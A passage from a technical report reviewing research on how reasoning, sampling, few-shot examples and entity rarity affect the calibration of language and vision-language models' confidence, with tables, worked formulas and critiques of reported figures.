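Masking the answer restored nearly all the discrimination that reasoning had removed on OK-VQA, but much less of it on MathVista. A likely reason is that a calculation still implies its result when the result is hidden, as in "3 + 6 = [mask]". The random masks show that masking also disrupts mathematical reasoning more.

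A small experiment with 200 MathVista questions shows why samples need to be independent. Qwen3-VL-8B was asked to reason and answer again in the same conversation, with its earlier attempt still visible. After one round, the probability it assigned to its answer rose almost to 1.

### Calibration with and without reasoning

Welch and colleagues measured calibration on OK-VQA, MathVista, the expert-level questions of MMMU-Pro-Vision, and a task of identifying cat and dog breeds. They compared the product of the answer's token probabilities, the agreement among ten samples, and a self-check similar to P(True), in which the model says whether it is confident in its answer. The table shows ECE without and with reasoning, averaged from the separate results for the four datasets.

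| Model | Token probability | Self-check | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.407 → 0.442 | 0.470 → 0.413 | 0.509 → 0.331 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.240 → 0.297 | 0.346 → 0.315 | 0.285 → 0.198 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.242 → 0.272 | 0.273 → 0.240 | 0.306 → 0.207 |
| InternVL3 9B | 0.092 → 0.276 | 0.275 → 0.340 | 0.250 → 0.208 |

Reasoning worsened the ECE of token probabilities in 13 of the 16 model-dataset pairs, but improved the ECE of consistency confidence in all 16 and of the self-check in 10. The average ECE was 0.236 for consistency with reasoning and 0.245 for token probabilities without it. Switching to consistency when turning reasoning on therefore improves calibration little compared with using token probabilities without reasoning, but it avoids the loss that comes from continuing to use token probabilities.

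The change is clearest in InternVL3's results on MathVista. The ECE of its token probabilities rose from 0.047 to 0.200, while its accuracy fell only from 63.7% to 62.6%, so nearly all of the increase must come from changed confidence. The prediction rejection ratio of the token probabilities fell from 0.747 to 0.153. Consistency confidence improved on both measures, with ECE falling from 0.179 to 0.125 and the ratio rising from 0.532 to 0.699.

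Higher accuracy can't explain all of the improvement in consistency confidence. On OK-VQA, reasoning lowered the accuracy of all four models, yet the ECE of consistency fell in each. The samples must have agreed less often on wrong answers, or less often overall. On the breed-identification task, the ECE of consistency fell in all four models, but so did its discrimination. Recognising a breed needs little reasoning, so varied chains may add disagreement unrelated to the difficulty of the image.

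A reasoning model showed the same problem with token probabilities. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version of the 8B model trained to reason, got 80.3% of MathVista questions right, compared with 63.6% for the instruction-tuned version answering directly. The ECE of its token probabilities was slightly lower (0.189 against 0.214), but their prediction rejection ratio was 0.011, no better than random, compared with 0.767 for consistency. The model's accuracy had risen closer to its average confidence, but its confidence no longer indicated which answers were wrong.

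### When agreement is worth the cost

Drawing ten samples from a reasoning model requires generating ten full chains of reasoning. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few samples are enough. They used three text models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1) on 17 tasks. When they drew several samples, they calculated stated confidence by averaging the confidence numbers given with the most common answer. The combined measure is half this average plus half the share of samples that agree. The table gives AUROC.

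| Confidence | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Consistency | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

On average, stated confidence ranked answers better than consistency did at every sample size tested. Consistency is at a particular disadvantage with two samples because they can only agree or disagree, so most pairs of right and wrong answers get the same consistency score. Combining the two measures with two samples worked better than using either alone with eight, possibly because stated confidence breaks many of these ties.

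Law and AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, were exceptions where consistency did better than stated confidence. On AIME, consistency reached 0.826 with two samples and stated confidence reached 0.672, although this set has just 60 questions.

Del and colleagues also compared long and short reasoning in gpt-oss-20b with the same total number of tokens, and found that agreement ranked answers much less well when the reasoning was long. In a long chain, the model may already try several approaches and discard some, so more chains add less information. The vision-language results were the opposite on most tasks, but those models wrote much shorter chains, typically 40 to 500 tokens on average when prompted to reason. Del and colleagues did not report ECE, because they wanted to compare how well the scores ranked answers, regardless of each score's scale. Their results don't conflict with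 the finding that reasoning improves the calibration of consistency confidence, but they show that consistency is not necessarily the best way to find errors, especially with few samples.

### Longer reasoning and stated confidence

Stated confidence also comes after the reasoning, so a persuasive chain might raise it, but doubts or failed attempts in the chain can lower it. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025) tested four reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini) on questions from five datasets covering science, general knowledge and professional subjects.

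One study tested four zero-shot prompts. The first requested only an answer and a confidence, the second added step-by-step analysis, the third requested a confidence for each step, and the fourth requested five guesses with a confidence for each. On average, the choice of prompt made little difference to accuracy or calibration. The models reason without being asked, so a prompt for step-by-step reasoning adds little. The models were generally overconfident, often stating confidence above 85% even for wrong answers.

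Mei and colleagues ran o3-mini and Claude at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on average, but the effect depended on the questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5%. SimpleQA asks for short facts, which a model can't derive by reasoning if it never learned them. On those questions, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE got worse.

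They then looked at only the questions that a model got wrong at all three levels. Accuracy is zero on these, so ECE equals the mean stated confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,|0-\text{conf}_b|=\text{mean confidence}$$

From low to high reasoning effort, confidence in answers that stayed wrong rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. A user therefore can't take higher confidence after longer reasoning as evidence that a particular answer has improved. The result doesn't show that calibration got worse overall, because it leaves out every question that extra reasoning fixed, and confidence may have risen on right answers too.

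Calibration can also depend on how a model is asked to review reasoning. In another test, Mei and colleagues gave the reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked for a new confidence in the original answer. A neutral request slightly worsened average calibration, perhaps because a model that isn't looking for errors simply accepts the reasoning. A request to look for flaws improved average calibration, but the improvement came from DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, while Claude became more overconfident.

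Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, make the stronger claim that more reasoning can make models overconfident. They propose that a model commits to a first guess and then generates reasoning to support it. To test this, they ran Llama 3.1 8B three times on each of 47 trick questions and changed the instructions to vary the amount of reasoning. Mean confidence in the table is their accuracy plus their signed gap.

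| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | +0.493 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 0.732 | 0.981 | +0.249 | 0.104 |
| A structured solution | 0.653 | 0.989 | +0.336 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checking | 0.739 | 0.984 | +0.245 | 0.015 |

The reported ECEs can't be right if they describe the same answers as the other columns, because ECE is never smaller than the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy. The ECE with no reasoning, reported as 0.044, would have to be at least 0.493. The paper's argument that calibration worsens and then improves depends on these ECEs.

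Overconfidence, measured by the signed gap, halved between no reasoning and the most reasoning, which conflicts with the paper's title. It fell because accuracy rose by 28 percentage points and confidence by only 3. The model was almost certain of its answers throughout. The gap grew between the second and third rows, but with 47 questions, an 8-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance.

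Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge several limits. Only 574 of 1,368 responses were usable, and the rest may have been less confident, which would bias the results towards overconfidence. The share of usable responses may also have differed between instructions. They tested a 70-billion-parameter model, but only without reasoning, so they can't say whether larger models behave the same way.

### Chain-of-thought prompts in medicine

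Some evidence favours asking for reasoning. In *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro photographs and short histories of 300 mouth lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The model listed three possible diagnoses for each lesion, with probabilities. One prompt asked for these directly, one told the model to reason step by step without showing its reasoning, and one had it criticise its first choice.

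| Source of the diagnosis | Accuracy of first choice | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 49% | 0.291 | 0.279 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 55% | 0.238 | 0.247 |
| Self-criticism prompt | 49% | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| Two specialists, averaged | 61% | 0.152 | 0.252 |

The chain-of-thought prompt scored best of the three. But always giving a confidence equal to the model's accuracy would yield a Brier score of about 0.25 under any of these prompts, so even the best prompt did only slightly better than that. The specialists had a similar ECE but a much better Brier score, mainly because their confidence better separated right diagnoses from wrong ones.

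Part of the improvement in Brier score probably came from accuracy. Hassanein and colleagues describe the direct prompt as overconfident. If all its calibration errors were in that direction, its mean confidence was about 0.77. Turning a wrong answer at that confidence into a right one lowers its squared error from 0.59 to 0.05. Six more right answers in every hundred would lower the Brier score by about 0.03, which is more than half of the improvement.

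The difference may also be due to chance. Hassanein and colleagues did not test the calibration results for significance, and the differences in accuracy were not significant. Their figures don't fit a sample of 300 cases. They report that the direct and chain-of-thought prompts differed on only six cases, four in one direction and two in the other. A net difference of two cases would change accuracy by less than 1 percentage point in a sample of 300, but by about 6 points in a sample of 33, so the tests may have used a much smaller set.

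Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, so it probably reasoned even with the direct prompt. The study therefore compares the effects of different instructions, not the presence and absence of reasoning.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* found that no prompting strategy consistently improved calibration across its vision-language models. In Qwen3-VL, the effect of chain-of-thought prompts depended on how confidence was measured. On open-ended questions, the prompts lowered the ECE of consistency confidence from 0.356 to 0.292 in the 2B model and from 0.401 to 0.309 in the 8B model, and raised AUROC in both. For stated confidence in the 2B model, ECE rose from 0.414 to 0.447, although AUROC improved from 0.590 to 0.684. Averaging across models and confidence measures can hide such opposite effects.

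### Separating examples from reasoning

A few-shot chain-of-thought prompt adds both examples and reasoning, as in the LLaMA tests on reasoning tasks, and the two can have opposite effects on calibration. Separating them takes four prompts. These invented results are for token-probability confidence:

| | Model answers directly | Model reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Accuracy 60%, confidence 70%, gap +10 | Accuracy 72%, confidence 97%, gap +25 |
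| Examples | Accuracy 68%, confidence 76%, gap +8 | Accuracy 74%, confidence 98%, gap +24 |

The examples reduce the gap by 1 or 2 points, and reasoning increases it by 15 or 16. Someone who compared only the top-left and bottom-right cells would see a 14-point increase and might wrongly blame the examples.

If the examples in both columns contain only final answers, a model may copy that format and skip the reasoning, so the right-hand column needs either worked solutions or a clear instruction to reason. The length of worked solutions may also affect how much the model writes. One option is to use the same examples with final answers in both columns and change only the instruction. Welch and colleagues did something close to this on OK-VQA, with four example questions and short answers in the prompt. Reasoning still worsened the calibration of token probabilities in all four models, so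 a few examples without reasoning do not prevent the problem. They had no matching run without examples, so their results don't show whether the examples made the problem better or worse.

The REHEARSE experiments are closer to a full comparison, although they added feedback on past answers instead of ordinary solved examples. The feedback lowered ECE by nearly the same amount with and without a step-by-step instruction. That result is an average over four models, including o3-mini, which reasons with or without the instruction.

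### Few-shot prompts for reasoning models

Few-shot examples help less when a model already reasons and follows instructions well, and they can even lower accuracy. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that few-shot prompts consistently made R1 perform worse, and recommended describing the problem and the output format without examples. This may be because the model imitates the examples' short solutions instead of reasoning at its usual length. R1 is now nearly two years old, so newer models need to be tested separately.

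Lower accuracy doesn't by itself show that calibration got worse, because the examples may lower confidence too.

The few calibration results for reasoning models suggest that few-shot prompting has small effects. For example, gpt-oss-20b's Brier scores barely changed when the confidence request included three examples. Müller and colleagues also compared prompt layouts and found that some of these models learn an answer format poorly from examples without an instruction.

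For a reasoning model, the sensible baseline is a zero-shot prompt that states the task, the answer format and the confidence scale. An experimenter can then add examples while keeping the reasoning effort fixed, and record how many reasoning tokens the model uses under each prompt. If the examples shorten the reasoning, the experimenter can run the zero-shot prompt at a lower effort setting to test whether less reasoning alone produces the same change in calibration. The experimenter also needs to count unreadable replies, because Mei and colleagues found that models followed the required format less often when they reasoned for longer.

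## Calibration on uncommon questions

An uncommon question is about an entity or fact that appears rarely in a model's training text. Most benchmarks mix such questions with common ones, and researchers usually report one ECE for the whole set. A few-shot prompt can lower that error and still leave the model overconfident about obscure people, places or diseases, which are the topics on which users are least able to spot a wrong answer.

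### How a good average hides poor calibration

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 (the numbers are invented):

| Questions | Number | Confidence | Right | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 500 | 0.70 | 450 | −0.20 |
| Rare | 500 | 0.70 | 250 | +0.20 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.70 | 700 | 0 |

ECE is 0, and no choice of bins can reveal the problem, because all the answers have the same confidence. ECE also depends on the mix of questions. If a company's customers ask four rare questions for every common one, accuracy drops to 58%, 12 points below the confidence of 70%.

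Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, measured this hidden error, which statisticians call grouping loss. Let $S$ be the confidence in an answer, $C$ the accuracy among all answers with that confidence, $Q$ the true chance that this particular answer is right, and $Y$ the outcome. The Brier score then splits into three parts:

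$$\mathbb{E}(S-Y)^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}(S-C)^2}_{\text{calibration loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}(C-Q)^2}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}(Q-Y)^2}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

If every common question in the example has a 90% chance of a right answer and every rare one has a 50% chance, the calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04 and the irreducible loss is 0.17. Calibration loss is the reliability term from the earlier decomposition. Grouping loss measures discrimination that the model could have but lacks. It would fall to 0 here if the model lowered its confidence to 50% on rare questions and raised it to 90% on common ones. Researchers can only estimate a lower bound on grouping loss, because any set of groups may miss some of the variation in accuracy.

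Chen and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured a form of consistency confidence based on how far its repeated answers contradicted one another. Over the whole set, confidence was close to accuracy. Calibration was better for popular people than for obscure ones, as judged by the number of Wikipedia pages linking to them. It varied more by nationality, and was satisfactory for American and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

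Correcting average calibration does not necessarily correct calibration within groups. When Chen and colleagues applied a single correction to all of Mistral-7B's answers about who composed a song, calibration loss fell from 0.038 to 0.002, but grouping loss rose from 0.0095 to 0.0114. Grouping loss fell to almost zero only when they fitted a separate correction for each group.

### Confidence on rare subjects without examples

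*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that models usually make more errors as subjects become less popular, but their confidence does not fall in proportion. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found this pattern in recommendations of Amazon products. The share of Mistral's recommendations that existed in the catalogue fell from 52.1% on popular items to 28.2% on the least popular ones, and Claude's fell from 50.0% to 40.0%. Average stated confidence hardly changed for either model, and ECE on the least popular items was 0.588 for Mistral and 0.349 for Claude.

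*I-CALM* (2026) found a difference in newer models too. Under every prompt tested, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini both had lower ECEs and Brier scores on the most popular third of a set of facts than on the least popular third.

Rare subjects can also affect discrimination, and the effect depends on the source of the confidence. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on diagnosing rare diseases. The model's ECE was 0.42 on the less rare diseases and 0.73 on the rarest, while the AUROC of its average token log-probability fell from 0.79 to 0.36. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones, so keeping only the most confident answers would have been worse than choosing at random. The model's stated confidence, however, ranked its answers on the rarest diseases well, with an AUROC of 0.905. Both AUROCs for the rarest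 diseases are uncertain because very few of the model's answers there were right.

Stated confidence does not always do better than the probability of the whole answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia et al.) compares the two on PopQA, a question set with many obscure entities. For instruction-tuned models, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.59 and an AUROC of 0.65, while the probability of the whole answer had an ECE of 0.41 and an AUROC of 0.83.

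None of these comparisons varied the number of solved examples in the prompt. Another weakness is that questions about rare subjects may be harder for reasons other than rarity.

### Matched pairs of common and rare entities

*ComparisonQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addressed the second weakness with 283,455 pairs of multiple-choice questions in which only the entity differs. For example, a pair might ask where a famous university is and then where an obscure one is.

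They built each pair in four steps:

1. They counted each entity's relationships in DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. Entities with more than 185 were common and those with fewer than 107 were rare. They left out the ones in between.
2. They matched a common entity with a rare one of the same type, such as two universities or two trams.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote one question that fits both entities, based on their DBpedia descriptions.
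4. It then wrote four options of similar length: the right answer for each entity and one misleading answer for each.

Both questions in a pair therefore have the same wording and options but different right answers. In the test set of 28,348 pairs, the common entities have 629 relationships on average and the rare ones have 76. Three postgraduate students checked 200 pairs and judged 95.5% of them correct for both entities. About 9% of those had a shortcut, such as a question about a Sydney tram where only one option mentions Sydney. Shortcuts let a model answer without knowing the fact, so they make models seem to know rare facts better than they do.

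Pairing does not control for how common the fact is. Zong and colleagues point out that they measured only how common the entity is, and a famous person's school may be as obscure as a minor official's.

### GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the matched pairs

Zong and colleagues tested two closed models with a zero-shot, a few-shot and a chain-of-thought prompt, and had the models state their uncertainty as a percentage. They did not report ECE or any other calibration measure, so the signed gaps below were calculated for this report from the paper's figures. Each gap is the mean confidence (100 minus the average uncertainty) minus accuracy.

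| Model and prompt | Common: confidence, accuracy | Common: gap | Rare: confidence, accuracy | Rare: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 85.8, 93.9 | −8.0 | 69.0, 85.8 | −16.7 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 71.6, 93.9 | −22.4 | 54.2, 86.5 | −32.4 |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 89.6, 92.4 | −2.8 | 81.6, 85.5 | −3.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 86.5, 85.6 | +0.9 | 81.7, 73.9 | +7.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, few-shot | 74.3, 84.8 | −10.5 | 61.8, 72.8 | −10.9 |
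| GPT-4o-mini, chain-of-thought | 89.5, 86.3 | +3.2 | 87.7, 74.4 | +13.3 |

On rare entities, examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.76% to 86.54%, but its signed gap nearly doubled, from −16.7 to −32.4 points. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 73.85% to 74.39%, but its gap grew from +7.8 to +13.3 points. In both cases a small gain in accuracy came with worse calibration, with GPT-4o becoming more underconfident and GPT-4o-mini more overconfident.

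Few-shot examples lowered both models' confidence by 12 to 20 points, depending on the model and group, and chain-of-thought prompting raised it by 3 to 13. Accuracy never moved by more than 1.5 points, so nearly all the change in the gaps between confidence and accuracy came from confidence. Whether calibration improved depended mostly on whether the model was overconfident or underconfident to begin with. GPT-4o was underconfident on rare entities, so chain-of-thought prompting shrank its gap there from −16.7 to −3.8.

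With the zero-shot prompt, GPT-4o's confidence was 17 points lower on rare entities than on common ones, although its accuracy was only 8 points lower. GPT-4o-mini's confidence was only 5 points lower, although its accuracy was 12 points lower. With examples, GPT-4o-mini's confidence and accuracy both fell by 12 points from common to rare entities. Its few-shot confidence was about 11 points too low in both groups, so adding the same amount to every confidence score would correct the average in each. No single adjustment could do that for its zero-shot confidence, which was nearly right on common entities and too high on rare ones.

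The gaps may compare confidence in one set of answers with accuracy on another, because the appendix gives one prompt for producing uncertainty and others for measuring accuracy, and it leaves unclear whether both figures come from the same run. The size of a signed gap is also only a lower bound on ECE. GPT-4o's few-shot ECE on rare entities would be at least 0.324, but its zero-shot ECE could be well above 0.167 if overconfidence on some questions cancelled underconfidence on others.

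The meaning of a reported "20% uncertainty" is also unclear. It may mean an 80% chance of being right, as the calculation assumes. But on a question with four options, 100% uncertainty might mean a pure guess, which is right 25% of the time. Confidence would then be 100 minus three-quarters of the uncertainty. On this reading, GPT-4o's gap on rare entities still grows with examples, from −9.0 to −20.9, and GPT-4o-mini's still grows with chain-of-thought prompting, from +12.4 to +16.4. But GPT-4o-mini's few-shot result no longer holds, because its gap shrinks from +12.4 to −1.4.

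### Why lower perplexity is not better calibration

Zong and colleagues measured uncertainty in 14 open models as the perplexity of a statement that combines the question with its right answer. They compared a zero-shot prompt with one containing four examples, one for each answer letter. The table shows the change from the zero-shot prompt to the four-example prompt.

| Model | Perplexity, rare | Rare perplexity ÷ common perplexity | Accuracy, rare | Common accuracy minus rare accuracy |
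|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 211 → 22 | 1.69 → 1.10 | 52.2% → 68.4% | 12.3 → 11.7 points |
| Llama-3 8B | 82 → 24 | 1.50 → 1.08 | 53.8% → 61.0% | 12.1 → 14.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct 8B | 87 → 22 | 1.48 → 1.09 | 70.0% → 69.1% | 10.1 → 10.7 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct | 40 → 12 | 1.43 → 1.08 | 65.3% → 67.5% | 7.6 → 6.2 points |

When the prompt included examples, Gemma-2 9B's perplexity on rare entities fell by almost 90%, and the perplexity gap between rare and common entities nearly vanished. The accuracy gap, however, stayed near 12 points. If lower perplexity indicates less doubt, the model may have become almost as sure about rare entities as about common ones without becoming more reliable on them.

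That conclusion is too strong, because the perplexity is measured on the *correct* statement, whatever answer the model chose. It therefore doesn't measure the model's confidence in its own answer, and it isn't on a scale that can be compared with accuracy. Examples also lower perplexity by making the format familiar. Llama-3.1-Instruct's perplexity fell by three-quarters while its accuracy dropped slightly.

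The narrowing of the ratio may even be a product of the arithmetic. Suppose the few-shot calculation averaged over all the text, meaning the four examples and the test statement. If the five parts are about equally long, then

$$\ln(\text{perplexity})=\tfrac45\,e+\tfrac15\,s$$

where $e$ and $s$ are the average negative log-probabilities of the tokens in the examples and in the statement. The examples are the same for common and rare entities, so the log of the ratio between them would shrink to a fifth of its zero-shot value. For Gemma-2 9B, that predicts a ratio of 1.11, and the reported figures give 1.10. In all 14 models, the log of the ratio shrank to between 18% and 22% of its zero-shot value. Zong and colleagues do not say which tokens they included, but the match is close enough to suggest that the examples were among them. In that case, Gemma's drop from 211 to 22 could have happened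 without any change in how probable the model found the statement.

Examples made most of the base models much more accurate but helped the instruction-tuned ones little. Zong and colleagues attribute this to models learning the multiple-choice format from the examples. That helped on questions about common and rare entities alike, so the difference in accuracy between them remained.

A format cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured how high models ranked the first token of the right answer on questions they got wrong with at least 95% confidence. On PopQA, the median rank was 42 for Mistral-7B and 16 for Qwen-8B. The token was not among the 100 most probable in about 35% of Mistral's cases on PopQA, compared with fewer than 8.3% of cases on the better-known facts of TriviaQA.

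### Wrong answers that are better known than the right one

A model that lacks a rare fact may answer with a more familiar name. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested this with six models on questions about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the question's entity and the answer.

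Between about 40% and 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the right answer, depending on the dataset. The tendency was strongest for birthplaces, where the median wrong city had 186 language editions and the median right one had 75. ChatGPT also often repeated the same wrong cities, and only 13% of its wrong birthplaces were distinct. For films, however, the median wrong director had only 5 language editions, while the median right one had 21.

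Confidence in wrong answers often rose with familiarity. Ni and colleagues measured ChatGPT's confidence by its token probabilities. After controlling for each entity's own popularity, they found that confidence in wrong answers correlated with the number of shared articles at 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, but only 0.04 for birthplaces. For films and songs, the correlation was no weaker in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 than in the 7-billion-parameter version. The researchers note that these correlations do not prove that popularity causes overconfidence.

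Popularity also helps predict whether an answer is right, beyond what the model's confidence shows. Ni and colleagues trained a small network to make this prediction, first from confidence alone and then from confidence and the number of shared articles. ECE hardly changed, from 0.052 to 0.050, but AUROC rose from 0.840 to 0.877. Right answers tended to share many more articles with the question than wrong ones, even when the wrong ones were well known.

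Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tried to isolate the effect of popularity by changing only the wrong options to each question. In their hardest version, all three wrong options are more popular than the right one, measured by Wikipedia page views. Some strong models did worse with these options than with randomly chosen ones. On 874 multi-step questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7% and o1-mini's from 70.1% to 64.5%. But average accuracy across 22 open models and four datasets rose slightly, from 42.5% to 43.8%. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a famous name with no link to the question can be easy to rule out.

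They also added solved examples for one model, Llama-3-8B, on the hardest version of the 874 questions:

| Examples | Accuracy | Picks among the two most popular options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.5% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| 10 | 47.5% | 54.8% |

They conclude that examples strengthen the preference for popular options, probably because the examples themselves contain popular entities. The evidence for this is weak. The last column counts picks of either of the two most popular options out of four. The right answer is always the least popular, so all these picks are wrong, and the accuracy and the last figure in a row can't add up to more than 100%. In the last row they add up to 102.3%, so at least one of them must be wrong. If the accuracy is right, the last figure can be at most 52.5%, which is less than a point above the zero-shot rate. Even the reported rise of 3.1 points amounts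 to only 27 questions, and there are no confidence intervals.

With zero-shot prompting, Llama-3-8B got 54.5% of the questions wrong, and 95% of those errors were one of the two most popular options. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 67%. The model therefore strongly favoured popular options even without examples in the prompt.

Abdallah and colleagues did not report how examples affected confidence. With zero-shot prompts, average confidence was about the same whether models picked an unpopular option (0.526) or a very popular one (0.524), but accuracy was 46.4% for unpopular options and 3.5% for very popular ones. Much of this gap comes from the design, since the most popular options in this version are always wrong. The same confidence might be reasonable on ordinary questions, where a popular answer is often right.

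### Running a rarity check

A rarity check repeats the comparison between zero-shot and few-shot prompts separately on common and rare questions. The first step is to choose a measure of how common each question's subject is. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers rely on proxies:

| Proxy | What it counts | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | Visits to the entity's Wikipedia page | Abdallah and colleagues |
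| Backlinks | Wikipedia pages that link to the entity | Chen and colleagues |
| Sitelinks | Language editions of Wikipedia that cover the entity | Ni and colleagues |
| Relationships | Facts about the entity in DBpedia | Zong and colleagues |
| Shared articles | Wikipedia articles that mention both the entity and the answer | Ni and colleagues |

Page views are easy to get and work fairly well. Abdallah and colleagues compared them with the probability that each of 22 models gave to an entity's name, and found an average rank correlation of 0.70 (range 0.51 to 0.85). Shared articles come closer to measuring how common the *fact* is, and Ni and colleagues found they were generally the best predictor of accuracy. All these proxies rely on Wikipedia or data drawn from it, so they may be inaccurate for subjects that are well known mainly in a specialist field. If two proxies give different results,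 both results are worth reporting.

The groups should depend only on the question and its right answer. Grouping by the answer the model chose mixes rarity with correctness, as in the comparison of popular and unpopular picks above. It also lets a question change groups when the prompt changes.

The next step is to match the two groups in difficulty, ideally with pairs like those in ComparisonQA. Another option is to generate both groups from the same template or rule. *CommonWhy* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, derives its common and rare questions from the same commonsense rules, so only the popularity of the entities should differ. Leaving out the middle third of the popularity range makes the contrast clearer.

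Both prompts then have to answer the same questions in both groups. The useful figure is how much more the signed gap changes on rare questions than on common ones:

$$\bigl(\text{gap}_{\text{rare}}^{\text{few}}-\text{gap}_{\text{rare}}^{\text{zero}}\bigr)-\bigl(\text{gap}_{\text{common}}^{\text{few}}-\text{gap}_{\text{common}}^{\text{zero}}\bigr)$$

In ComparisonQA, examples lowered GPT-4o's gap by 15.6 points on rare entities and 14.3 on common ones, so they made the model less confident in general rather than specifically about rare entities. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap fell by 18.7 and 11.4 points, so examples lowered its confidence noticeably more on rare entities.

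An evaluation should report accuracy, mean confidence, ECE, AUROC and the Brier score separately for each group, with confidence intervals. These intervals are wide for small groups. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, the 95% interval for mean confidence minus accuracy is about ±9 points with 100 questions and ±4.5 points with 400. The groups should be the same size, because chance inflates ECE more in smaller groups. The evaluation should also compare each Brier score with its own group's baseline, since the two groups usually differ in accuracy.

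With more than two groups, a single summary number can help. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) defines multicalibration as calibration within every group, even when groups overlap. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) computes ECE within each group and reports the highest value, which it calls MaxECE. MaxECE reflects a large error in a small group, which an average weighted by group size could hide. But the highest of many noisy values tends to be high by chance, so MaxECE is informative only if every group is reasonably large.

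The last step is to vary the rarity of the examples, because a prompt whose examples are all about famous people may bias the model toward famous names. An experimenter can build three few-shot prompts with common, rare and mixed examples, drawing several sets of each and keeping the question types, answer positions and format the same. If the examples state a confidence, all three prompts need the same values, because models may copy them. If popular wrong answers increase only with the common examples, the choice of examples is the likely cause, and mixed ones may fix it. If they increase with all three prompts, the cause is more likely to be something the prompts share, such as their format.

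A rarity check can usefully include a group of questions about things that do not exist. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) included 100 invented entities, such as the "Gulf of Varennes", about which a model should state no facts. Any confident answer about such an entity is an error, so counting these answers under each prompt shows whether few-shot examples make the model more likely to make up an answer.

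## Correcting confidence after the prompt is chosen

Someone with 50 labelled questions can put them all in the prompt, use them all to correct the model's confidence afterwards, or divide them between the two. The correction, called recalibration, involves fitting a function that turns raw confidence into a better calibrated value. Ordinary fitting can't reuse the questions in the prompt, because the prompt already gives the model their answers.

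Abbas, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration*, compared two uses of ten extra examples. They gave GPT-2-XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, a prompt with four examples, then either added the ten to the prompt or used them to fit a linear correction of the label probabilities. The table gives accuracy.

| Use of the ten extra examples | SST-2 | TREC (question types) | Subj (subjective or objective) |
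|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 66.3% | 24.0% | 52.8% |
| Added to the prompt | 68.9% | 35.9% | 69.3% |
| Used to fit a correction | 86.2% | 45.9% | 72.9% |

The correction helped more on all three datasets. It adjusts each label separately, so it can change which label the model chooses, whereas most recalibration methods change only the confidence. But the comparison covers only accuracy, and it uses a weak model that was close to guessing on Subj.

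### Three ways to rescale confidence

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling follow the same steps:

1. Run the chosen prompt on labelled questions that are not in it, and record each confidence $p$ and whether the answer was right.
2. Convert each confidence to log-odds, $x=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Find the constants that give the lowest log loss on these answers.
4. Apply the same constants to new answers.

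Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by its one constant, $T$. Platt scaling has two constants, $a$ and $b$:

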